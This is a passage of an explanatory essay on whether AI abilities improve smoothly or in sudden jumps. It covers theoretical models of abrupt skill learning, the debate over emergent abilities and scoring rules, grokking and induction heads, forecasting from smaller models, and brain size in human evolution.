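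Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on 500 artificial puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether three positions, specific to that puzzle, contained an odd or an even number of ones. As the networks grew or received more data, the total loss fell along a power law, while the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then collapsed. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, ran a similar experiment with 64 puzzles and found that the drop in total loss was spread over a stretch of training 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical puzzle.

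Puzzles of this kind are designed to have separate pieces, but language may not divide that way. Most of a language model's predictions improve at several model sizes rather than at one, and Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that their model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. A rival "Domino" model, which also assumes discrete skills, seems to fit published results on training steps better.

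### Why a single skill can arrive suddenly

The quanta model assumes that a network learns each skill abruptly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives this abruptness from a simplified model of training, in which the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, a and b, one from each of two layers. Training changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. Both start out tiny, so they change slowly for a long time. As they grow, each speeds up the other's growth, until the skill is nearly complete and the remaining error is too small to drive further change.

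The result is an S-shaped curve with an exact formula. If a skill starts at a fraction m₀ of its full strength, its strength at time t is 1/(1 + (1/m₀ − 1)·e^(−ct)), where c is proportional to how often the skill comes up. With m₀ at 0.0001, the skill stays below 1% of its full strength for half the time it needs to reach 50%. A skill that comes up a tenth as often follows the same curve ten times more slowly. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that every skill in a model with only one layer starts to improve immediately, without the long wait.

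If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, these curves add up to a total loss that falls smoothly as a power law. The exponents are α/(α+1) for training time and for data, α for the number of parameters, and α/(α+2) for computation when model size and training time are optimally balanced. With α = 1, halving the loss takes twice the parameters, four times the training time and eight times the computation.

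Nam, Fonseca and colleagues then compared the formulas with a real two-layer network that was learning five of the parity puzzles. After they adjusted their model to fit how a network learned one puzzle, it predicted roughly when the ability to solve each of the others would appear, though the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each puzzle. To keep the mathematics tractable, they assumed that the model already has the skills and only needs to strengthen them, and that no input requires two skills, so skills cannot interfere with one another.

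Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result without those two assumptions. A "teacher" network produces the right answers by adding up the outputs of many neurons. Each teacher neuron responds to its own direction in the space of inputs, and the weight of the p-th neuron is proportional to p^(−β), with β above 1/2. A "student" network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts it slightly at each step to reduce its error on a new random example. The student has to learn the teacher's directions from these examples.

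The student network's neurons start out pointing in random directions, so they align only very weakly with the teacher's. In the simplest case, the square of a neuron's alignment grows as 1/(1/m₀ − 8at), where m₀ is the squared alignment at the start and a is the weight of the teacher neuron. If m₀ is 0.001, the squared alignment is only 0.002 halfway through the waiting time, 0.01 after nine-tenths of it and 0.1 after 99%. Then it quickly approaches 1.

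Ren and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the length of each of these transitions relative to the wait before it shrinks toward zero as the number of input dimensions grows. The p-th neuron takes about p^β times as long to learn as the first, and the total loss falls smoothly with training time t, as t^(−(2β−1)/β), until the student runs out of neurons. With β = 1, the loss is proportional to 1/t, and learning the hundredth neuron removes about 1% of the remaining loss.

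The proof assumes that the inputs are random noise in a space with far more dimensions than the teacher has neurons, that the teacher's directions are all at right angles, and that the student starts with tiny weights. Ren and colleagues also chose a type of neuron that gives the student almost no useful signal at first, which guarantees a long flat stretch. These conditions don't describe a commercial language model, so the theorem cannot show that such models learn in sudden steps. But it does show that a total can follow a smooth power law even when every part of it changes abruptly, so a smooth total is poor evidence that each ability improves smoothly.

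### When the total jumps too

If a model learns a thousand skills suddenly, but at different times, and each removes 0.1% of the loss, the total loss can still follow the sceptics' smooth curve. For the total to jump, a large share of the gains has to come at once.

Learning one heavily used skill could cause a jump. In the original quanta model this cannot happen late in training, because the network learns the most used skills first. But Minniti and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by the share of examples that require it. Suppose one skill comes up a tenth as often as the most common skill, which makes it a thousand times as common as the hundredth skill in the table above. If it is also more than a thousand times as hard to learn as the others, the network will still lack it after learning a hundred ordinary skills. The loss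 is then about 0.11, of which the missing skill accounts for 0.1, so learning that skill removes 91% of the remaining loss at once.

A prerequisite that unlocks many other skills would have a similar effect. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network that has to learn to compute x⁸. Learning this directly may be very hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. They therefore let a skill's difficulty depend on what the network has already learned, and order skills so that some are prerequisites for others. They can still derive a smooth power law if deeper levels of the order contain more skills and each of those skills is rarer in the right proportion.

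A bottleneck in that order would break the smoothness. Suppose that every skill from the 102nd to the 1,000th requires the 101st, and that a network has enough parameters and data for all of them but has not learned the 101st. Its loss stalls near 0.01. Once it learns the missing skill, it can learn the other 899, and the loss can fall to 0.001 with no further parameters or data. This is close to what rwallace means by lopsidedness in the case of apes and humans. Whether the drop counts as a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. It is a jump compared with the flat stretch just before it, but relative to the longer trend, much of it is the network catching up with what its parameters and data already allowed.

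In a small experiment reported in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained networks on an invented language with rules of grammar and restrictions on which words can go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. Once a network had learned these two general structures, its performance on several narrower tasks suddenly began to improve. Lubana and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for such cases, in which performance on several tasks improves at the same time because the network has learned a structure they share.

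They explain the timing with percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered connections join up into a whole. Its simplest case starts with many points and adds links between randomly chosen pairs. Let c be the average number of links at each point. While c is below 1, all the clusters are small. With a million points and c at 0.5, the largest cluster typically contains a few dozen points. Once c is above 1, a single cluster contains a substantial share of all the points.

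A point lies outside the large cluster only if none of its links leads into the cluster. When links are random, the probability of this is e^(−cS), where S is the cluster's share of all points, so S = 1 − e^(−cS). If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. At c = 1.5, the positive solution is S = 0.58.

| Average links per point | Share of points in the largest cluster | Average size of the cluster around a random point |
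|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | close to 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | close to 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | close to 0 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 18% | grows with the network |
| 1.5 | 58% | grows with the network |
| 2 | 80% | grows with the network |

The links are identical and arrive at a steady rate, and the share grows continuously from zero. Yet the network changes from a collection of fragments into a connected whole within a fairly narrow range. If knowledge resembles such a network, with facts as points and inferences as links, a steady supply of new links could bring a sudden gain in what a system can work out. The evidence from the invented language is far from enough to show whether this resemblance holds for any real AI system.

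The total could also jump because a new mechanism takes over beyond the tested range, as Monte Carlo tree search did in Go. That mechanism may have been at work all along, but too weakly to notice. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified model that learns from AI-generated data in which the rarest cases are missing. Its error first falls along a power law and then levels off, because more of the same data can't supply the missing cases. If a small share of the data comes from the real world, the error eventually starts falling again, but a smaller share makes the plateau last longer.

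Suppose, as a rough example, that frequencies fall as k^(−1.5) and the generated data cover only the hundred most common cases. The error levels off after about a thousand examples. If 1% of the data are real, it starts to fall again after about 100,000 examples, and if none are, it never does. The two curves look alike through most of the plateau, as in the opening counterexample, but here they come from a learning process instead of being chosen by a mathematician. The error resumes its fall at an ordinary pace, so there is no jump. But someone who had measured only the plateau in the 1% case would have wrongly concluded that more data had stopped helping for good.

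### Warnings before a threshold

Some thresholds have measurable warning signs. In the network of random links, the share of points in the largest cluster stays near zero until c reaches 1, so that share alone gives no warning. But the average size of the cluster around a random point is 1/(1 − c), which rises from 2 at c = 0.5 to 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. Fermi's neutrons followed the same formula, with k in place of c.

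The student network of Ren and colleagues gives an even clearer signal, if one tracks the right quantity. Its squared alignment rises only from 0.001 to 0.002 during the first half of the wait. But the reciprocal of that number falls in a straight line from 1,000 to 500 over the same period, and extending the line gives the approximate time of the transition.

In each case, the warning appears in a different quantity from the one that jumps. To plot the student's alignment, an observer has to know which direction the student is about to discover, which amounts to knowing the skill in advance. Lubana and colleagues recommend working backwards by finding tasks that improved together, identifying the structure they share, and building a test for that structure. The test could then show when a later training run is about to improve. This should work for transitions that someone has already seen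 in an earlier model, but it is much less useful for the first system to cross a threshold, which is the system the dispute is about.

Michaud and colleagues suggest another way to forecast when a skill will appear, which is to estimate how often it would help predict the training text. In the quanta model, that frequency determines the order in which skills are learned. The method would fail for skills that are much harder than their frequency suggests, such as the heavy skill described above.

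### Curves that allow for a break

Researchers who extrapolate AI performance usually fit a single power law, which assumes that no break lies ahead. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for breaks. With one break, it reads

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

Here y is a measure such as the error rate, x is the resource and a is the limit that y approaches. The curve breaks at d, and a smaller f makes the break sharper. When x is well below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. Each additional break adds another factor of the same form.

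Caballero and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts large-scale results from smaller-scale ones. It extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no rival formula came first on more than 14% of the image tasks or 10% of the language tasks. Real curves evidently bend often enough for the added flexibility to improve predictions. In most of these tests, however, the data used for the fit came from near a break, so the formula was often predicting the rest of a bend from its beginning when it succeeded.

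The formula shows that a sharp break can be undetectable without data near it. If c₀ is 0.05 and c₁ is 1, halving the reducible error takes about a million times the resources before the break and only about twice the resources after it. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, the reducible error at half the resources of the break is already a third below the old power law, which is easy to see. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, the difference at the same point is 0.01%, and ordinary noise between training runs would hide it. Data up to that point would then fit a curve with no break just as well as one with a break at d or at 100d.

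A more cautious forecaster could assign probabilities to many possible curves instead of choosing one. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) takes this approach, partly because some measured curves improve, suddenly get worse and then improve again. The spread of such a forecast shows uncertainty that a single curve leaves out, but far from the data, that spread depends mainly on the forecaster's prior assumptions about how often curves break.

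### How much a jump-free range proves

A long smooth range still shows that the measured quantity had no threshold within that range, which counts against any theory that predicted one there. It is harder to say how strongly this counts against a jump in the next range.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a starting point for estimating the chance of a jump. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources has the same unknown chance of containing a jump, and that, before any evidence, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n tenfold increases without a jump, the chance of one in the next is 1/(n + 2). After ten, that chance is 1 in 12, or about 8%, and the chance of at least one jump in the next ten is 10 in 21, or about 48%. Even on these assumptions, then, the record gives fair confidence that the next tenfold increase will be free of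 jumps, but little better than even odds that all of the next ten will be.

The rule also depends on what counts as a range. Ten factors of ten lead from one unit of resources to ten billion. Someone who counted single units would have seen about ten billion of them without a jump, and would put the chance of a jump at the next unit at about 1 in ten billion. But the next factor of ten contains ninety billion units, nine times as many as all the earlier ones, so the same rule gives a 90% chance of a jump within it. Counting by factors of ten and counting by units use the same record. They differ only in whether they treat equal factors or equal additions as alike, and we can't tell from the record which is right.

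Suppose instead that there is an even chance that one threshold exists, equally likely to lie in any of the first twenty factors of ten, and that otherwise there is none. After ten factors of ten without a jump, the probability that the threshold exists has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, so a jump is less likely overall. But the probability that the threshold lies in the next factor of ten has risen from 2.5% to 3.3%, because there are fewer places left for it to be.

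Laplace's rule can give a poor estimate when the ranges are not alike, as when points are linked at random. Raising the average number of links at each point from 1/1,024 to one takes ten doublings, and no large cluster appears in any of them. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 12 chance that one will appear in the eleventh doubling. But the eleventh doubling joins 80% of the points into a single cluster, as anyone who knew how clusters form would have expected.

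The sceptics and their critics disagree about whether future ranges of AI development will resemble past ones in relevant ways. If larger computers only run the same kind of search for longer, they will, and the smooth record is good evidence that progress will stay smooth. The critics are thinking of a range where something new begins, such as an AI system doing most of the work of designing its successor. No past range included that, so observing another smooth range without it would not show what to expect once it begins.

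## Do AI models gain abilities suddenly?

Much of the recent argument about jumps concerns language models, whose loss falls smoothly while their scores on particular tests may stay flat for a long time and then climb. An ability is called emergent if performance is near chance in smaller models and well above chance in larger ones. Whether emergent abilities are evidence against the sceptics depends on three properties that people often confuse. A gain may be sudden (it arrives over a narrow range of scale), unpredicted (nobody forecast it from smaller models), or achieved with few added resources. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

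### The claims of 2022

Jason Wei and colleagues collected the best-known examples of sudden gains in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They plotted test scores for several families of models against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On sums such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations (a model with 13 billion parameters), then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, an exam with four-option questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. On a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance at about 5 × 10²³ operations, while Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴.

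Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks assembled by about 450 researchers. They measured how abruptly scores rose on each task and noticed that the tasks with abrupt rises often involved several steps or used a brittle scoring rule, which gives a nearly correct answer no more credit than a nonsensical one.

All these models are now obsolete, and current systems do three-digit sums easily. The dispute continues because it is about what caused the shape of the curves.

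### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo took up the point about brittle scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the earlier formula for long tasks also applies to tokens. A model that gets each token right with probability p has an expected score of p¹⁰ on a ten-token answer, which is 0.1% at p = 0.5 and 35% at p = 0.9.

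The loss on a single token is −ln p, so the score also equals e^(−10 × loss). Suppose each tenfold increase in computation halves this loss. Real models improve much more slowly, but this rate keeps the table short.

| Computation | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 65% |

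The middle column rises by less at each step, as the sceptics expect, while the right-hand column starts near zero and then rises sharply, even though nothing abrupt has happened inside the model.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact-match scoring with a count of how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the sharp rise became gradual. When they kept exact-match scoring but asked many more questions, they found that the smaller models were above chance. A short test can miss a weak ability, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a hundred-question test about 90% of the time.

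On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a rule that gave full credit when the model assigned the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. Under the second rule, a small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a model gives the correct option 24% and the leading wrong option 26%, moving two percentage points from the wrong option to the correct one is enough. The three researchers also produced apparent emergent abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing strict enough scoring rules.

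They were careful to say that large models might still have genuine emergent abilities, and that they were disputing only the evidence offered up to then. Their argument also does less to rule out sudden gains than its title suggests. A strict scoring rule is often the right one, since a bank transfer with nine of the account number's ten digits correct goes to the wrong account. For anyone who needs the whole answer, the model did go from useless to useful over a fairly short range. But someone who had tracked the smooth measure, p, could have seen the rise coming, so the result bears mainly on whether such gains can be predicted.

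### Changes that remain under smoother measures

Scoring does not explain every plateau, because some remain under a finer measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them at intervals during training. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. Scores on MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and a set of school mathematics problems stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. On the exams, the pattern persisted when the team measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

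However, the curves bend at the threshold more than they jump. If the loss follows the exponent of 0.05 mentioned earlier and has no floor, reducing it from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about seven times the computation. Part of the plateau on the exams may also come from their format, since a model has to learn that the letter B stands for the second option before its knowledge of chemistry can affect its score. That would be a real bottleneck, but a much less interesting one than a sudden gain in understanding. The 2.2 threshold depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so it isn't a general constant.

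Chance can also make abilities appear suddenly. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with different abilities. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small models on artificial tasks, such as counting, and then tested them on longer sequences than those used in training. For some tasks and sizes, the copies split into two groups, depending on whether they had learned a method that worked on longer sequences. The probability of learning such a method changed smoothly with size, but the same series of model sizes could show either steady or sudden improvement, depending on the seeds.

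Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises evenly from 13.5% to 81.5%, in steps of 17 points. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size will get only scores of 90% or 5%, and its graph may show a sudden jump at almost any size. The largest models are so expensive that companies don't train dozens of copies to find the average. Zhao's team also found that MMLU scores fell into two groups across populations of language models, so the effect extends beyond toy tasks, though nobody has measured it at the largest scale.

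For these models the jump is real and partly unpredictable. Researchers could estimate the odds of success at the next size by repeating small runs, but however careful they were, they could not predict whether a single expensive run would succeed.

There is also evidence of abrupt change in a very small model. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 3.6 million parameters to write one character at a time, using a small collection of Shakespeare's text. They tracked the average length of the words it produced, how many were correct and incorrect, and how far word counts departed from random scatter. Early in training, these measures changed together as the output went from fragments to recognisable words, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The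 results were plotted against an ordinary count of training steps, so the effect did not come from using a logarithmic axis.

Hong and Hong's answer to Schaeffer, that their measures are continuous and have no arbitrary cutoff, is only partly convincing. A five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are right, so the probability of a correct word is again p⁵, and the other measures depend on the same words. The study also used a single model, so it can't distinguish a general transition from a chance result of one random seed. It does weaken the claim that abrupt changes occur only in very large models.

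Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra looked for changes in loss that averaging conceals. Their *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits each change in loss by training example and by the direction in which the model's parameters are moving. It then groups examples whose losses change in the same way at the same time. In models trained on arithmetic and on ordinary language, the loss for many of these groups dropped sharply while the overall loss curve stayed smooth, and the groups corresponded to recognisable skills. The quanta model predicts this pattern. However, the method finds breakthroughs only after they have happened, and it doesn't establish that language models learn most of what they know this way.

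### Slow progress out of sight

Researchers have watched what happens during the plateau in some small networks. One example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, starts to get new ones right. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022. They trained small transformers on equations in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It was nearly perfect on those within 1,000 training steps, but took almost a million to become equally good on the other half.

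In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a similar network did addition modulo 113. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. This let them measure, at any point in training, how much of this method was present and how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

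The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes it gradually built the rotation method, but its performance on new examples hardly improved because the memorised answers still interfered. Training included a constant pressure to keep the parameters small, and between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes this pressure removed the memorised answers, which required larger parameters. Performance on new examples improved rapidly only then, after most of the useful learning had taken place.

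Language models can also get better at using earlier parts of a text during a short period of training. If a story introduces a woman called Ada Kovalenko and later says "Ada" again, a good guess for the next word is "Kovalenko". Parts of a transformer called induction heads make this kind of guess by finding the previous appearance of the current token and copying what followed it. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied these heads in 34 models. They compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, since a model that makes good use of context should have a lower loss later in the text. In models with at least two layers, this advantage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss during a short period early in training, when the induction heads also formed. Models with one layer did not show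 this change.

An induction head needs two layers because it has two parts. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it, and the second searches those records for a match. Neither part is much use for this purpose alone, so training does little to strengthen one until the other exists. Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2024) held some components of such a circuit in their finished state throughout training and watched the rest develop. They traced the sudden change to the interaction of three smaller components. The evidence for slow hidden growth is less complete for induction heads than for grokking, but the interaction resembles the two-layer model described earlier, in which each factor speeds up the growth of the other.

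The parity puzzles described earlier give the clearest example. If each string has 50 digits, there are 19,600 ways to choose the three positions that determine the answer. Someone who knows only two of those positions can still only guess, so accuracy stays at 50% until the network has very nearly solved the puzzle.

Boaz Barak, Ben Edelman and colleagues showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that the network makes gradual progress while its accuracy stays flat, rather than trying combinations at random until one works. Each training step changes the parameters attached to the three relevant positions slightly differently from the rest. These small differences accumulate, so the right positions slowly stand out. Someone who can see the parameters and knows which three positions to watch can therefore predict when the plateau will end.

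All of these cases involve either problems simple enough for people to reverse-engineer the solution, or one simple circuit. Two recent overviews show how far the research has spread beyond them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, covers progress measures and internal precursors of transitions, and includes forecasting among the possible safety uses of studying how models learn. Barez, Wu and colleagues think it is unclear whether current techniques are adequate for the failures that tests of behaviour miss, and that the gap between what models do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

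Zhilin Zhao's monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats emergence partly as a matter of measurement and partly as a feature of solvable models such as sparse parity. The two explanations are compatible, because strict scoring can exaggerate a transition that has a real mechanism. Both probably apply to some of the 2022 curves. Zhao also cautions that a scaling law may summarise how models behave without explaining the cause, so a smooth fit can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

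### What a steep line costs

Graphs of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis. If the axis is 12 centimetres long and runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ operations, each factor of ten takes up 2 centimetres. A score that is flat up to 10²² and climbs from there to 10²³ will appear as a flat line 8 centimetres long followed by what looks like a sudden jump, even though the model at the top of the climb took ten times as much computation as the one at the bottom. On an ordinary axis ending at 10²³, the flat part would fill the first tenth of the width and the climb the other nine-tenths.

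Both axes are valid. The logarithmic axis shows the effect of each multiplication of resources, but it makes the improvement look as if it took fewer resources than it did. The ordinary axis shows the effect of each added unit, but it squeezes the long record of failure into a small part of the graph.

The rise also takes time. At the fourfold annual growth in training computation that Ord cites, a factor of ten takes about 20 months. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it takes about 11 months. But companies don't release a model at every point along the way. Successive GPT models are about 70 times apart in compute, so a rise that spans a factor of ten could fit between one model and the next. Even within the GPT-3 series, there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. A graph line joining two such points may be steep simply because nobody trained a model in between.

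A discussion that followed Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, addressed how much computing power these rises require. Barak and Edelman mainly argue that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy, because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead. They draw on scaling laws for part of their case. Stories of an AI improving itself without limit, they say, assume that it can do so by rewriting its code without more hardware. They argue that if data and computation set hard limits on performance, such rewriting will run into diminishing returns too.

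A commenter accepted that some measures of progress improve smoothly but said that abilities need not. GPT-3 lay on the same loss curve as GPT-2, yet the commenter doubted that anyone would have predicted the abilities that came with the lower loss. The commenter also cited the parity research that Barak and Edelman had worked on, in which accuracy leaps sharply even though a hidden measure improves smoothly.

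Barak agreed that discontinuous improvements sometimes occur, but said that the horizontal axis in such graphs is typically something like the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each improvement still takes a large increase in parameters. He added that the claim about scaling laws was less about the shape of the curves than about how far software alone could go without more computation or data. The commenter conceded that logarithmic axes make many transitions look more abrupt than they are, and gave the original grokking paper as an example.

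By the end, both sides accepted that smooth loss does not guarantee smooth abilities. Barak's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks emergent abilities require no extra computation, but it doesn't address the other two properties. If five successive tenfold increases in computation add nothing to a score and the sixth adds 60 points, the gain is still a jump, even though it required much more computation.

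Some large gains have also required little extra computing power. The commenter mentioned chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In 2022, Wei and another group of colleagues reported that showing PaLM a few worked examples with the reasoning written out raised its score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. This took no further training, only a different prompt and a longer answer. Smaller models gained little or nothing from the same prompts, so PaLM's large-scale training had already provided most of what was needed, and the new prompt exposed an ability that standard prompts had missed. Estimates of the computing power needed for such a jump therefore depend on whether they include the earlier training.

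Commenters under the essay also discussed whether extra computation yields as little as it seems to. Barak described the power of AI systems as roughly proportional to the logarithm of their number of parameters. Another participant doubted this and proposed measuring a model's power by the number of smaller models it could replace. This participant thought that if one model does as much useful work as k models half its size, realistic values of k tend to be above 4. Barak pointed out that a model with twice the parameters needs about four times the computation, since it should also process twice as much data. Larger models therefore do more work per unit of computation only if k is above 4. He said he had been thinking of BIG-bench scores, which do rise roughly with the logarithm of size. As with chess ratings, both measures could be accurate for the same models.

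### Forecasts from smaller models

It is easier to test whether gains have to be unpredicted, because a forecaster can train small models, extrapolate, and check the result against a large one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2023. As well as GPT-4's loss, the company forecast how often the model would solve a group of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate over the problems, rather than the pass rate itself. That average fell along a power law in the smaller models, and the forecast was close.

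The same report describes a test, called Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. Models had to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among several earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, so extending the trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4. GPT-4 instead answered nearly every question correctly.

Forecasters have since predicted scores well on carefully chosen tasks. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a "model ladder", a set of small models, with about 1% of the computation needed for the two larger models they wanted to predict, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first predicted each larger model's loss on a task and then converted the loss into a score. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions for both models were within two percentage points of the actual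 scores. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues (2025) predicted scores directly from the amount of computation used in training, using models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that this extrapolated better than the two-stage method, in which errors can compound.

Small errors in the predicted loss compound when every token of an answer has to be correct. For a ten-token answer, a predicted loss of 0.10 per token gives a score of 37%. If the true loss is 0.12, the score will be 30%, and if it is 0.08, the score will be 45%. An error of 0.02 would hardly matter on a graph of the loss, but it changes the score by seven or eight points, and the effect is proportionally larger for longer answers.

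Scaling is much less predictable across many tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. In the rest, the trend bent, or scores fluctuated, failed to improve or got worse as models grew. Seemingly harmless changes, such as using a different body of text to measure the loss, could also alter the trend. So a formula that works for one laboratory's models and tests may fail for another's.

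In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues identified one reason such forecasts remain difficult. A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probability it gives the correct option and on how it spreads the remaining probability over the wrong ones. The probability of the correct option tends to improve steadily with scale, but the spread over the wrong options can change in ways that have little to do with scale. Each step in turning raw probabilities into a final score weakens the relationship with computing power. This supports the earlier argument that harsh scoring hides smooth trends, but it also shows that knowing the smooth trend is not always enough to predict the score.

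An ability that no small model shows is even harder to forecast. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task in question, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. More examples lowered that scale further. From this pattern they estimated the scale at which models without the extra training would begin to succeed. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computation would have the ability.

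The method needs a test for the ability and examples to train on, so it can't detect an ability that nobody has thought to look for. When it works, a factor of four in training computation gives about a year's warning at the recent rate of growth, and less if algorithms improve in the meantime.

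## Was the step from apes to humans a jump, and in what?

Human evolution is the critics' main example because a modest change in brains accompanied an enormous change in what humans eventually did. It happened only once and left a patchy record of bones and stone tools. Researchers can't rerun it to check whether luck played a part, as they can by retraining an AI model from a different seed. How much brains changed, how quickly, and which abilities changed with them are factual questions, and the answers depend on the measure.

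### Three times or four times as large

In the 2010 essay, rwallace said that brains in the human lineage roughly tripled, while Yudkowsky puts human brains at around four times the size of chimpanzee brains. The figures differ mainly because writers choose different starting and end points. *Australopithecus*, an early hominin (a species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees), had a braincase of about 450 millilitres some three million years ago. A living person's is about 1,350 millilitres, three times as large, according to *Messing with the mind*, a paper on enhancing the human brain. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a 2023 review of fossil skulls, starts with the earliest hominins, about seven million years ago, at 350 millilitres and ends with the *Homo sapiens* of the late Old Stone Age at 1,499. That is slightly more than a factor of four, and brains have shrunk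 somewhat since.

Volume is only a rough guide to how many neurons a brain has. A cow's brain and a chimpanzee's both weigh about 400 grams, but primates pack more neurons into the same space than many other mammals do. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who has counted them, says the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has 16 billion neurons, compared with 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. She gave these figures when commenting on a study she directed, *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution* (Gabi, Neves and colleagues, 2016). The whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

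| Comparison | From | To | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* to living humans, volume | 450 ml | 1,350 ml | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Earliest hominins to the Stone Age peak, volume | 350 ml | 1,499 ml | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Chimpanzees to humans, volume | about 400 ml | 1,350 ml | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Chimpanzees to humans, cortical neurons | 6–7 billion | 16 billion | 2.3–2.7 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Gorillas to humans, cortical neurons | 9 billion | 16 billion | 1.8 | 0.8 |

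None of these comparisons comes to much more than two doublings, so it matters little here whether the figure is three or four. The extra tissue is also not unusual in its make-up. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) argues this, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* confirms that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons.

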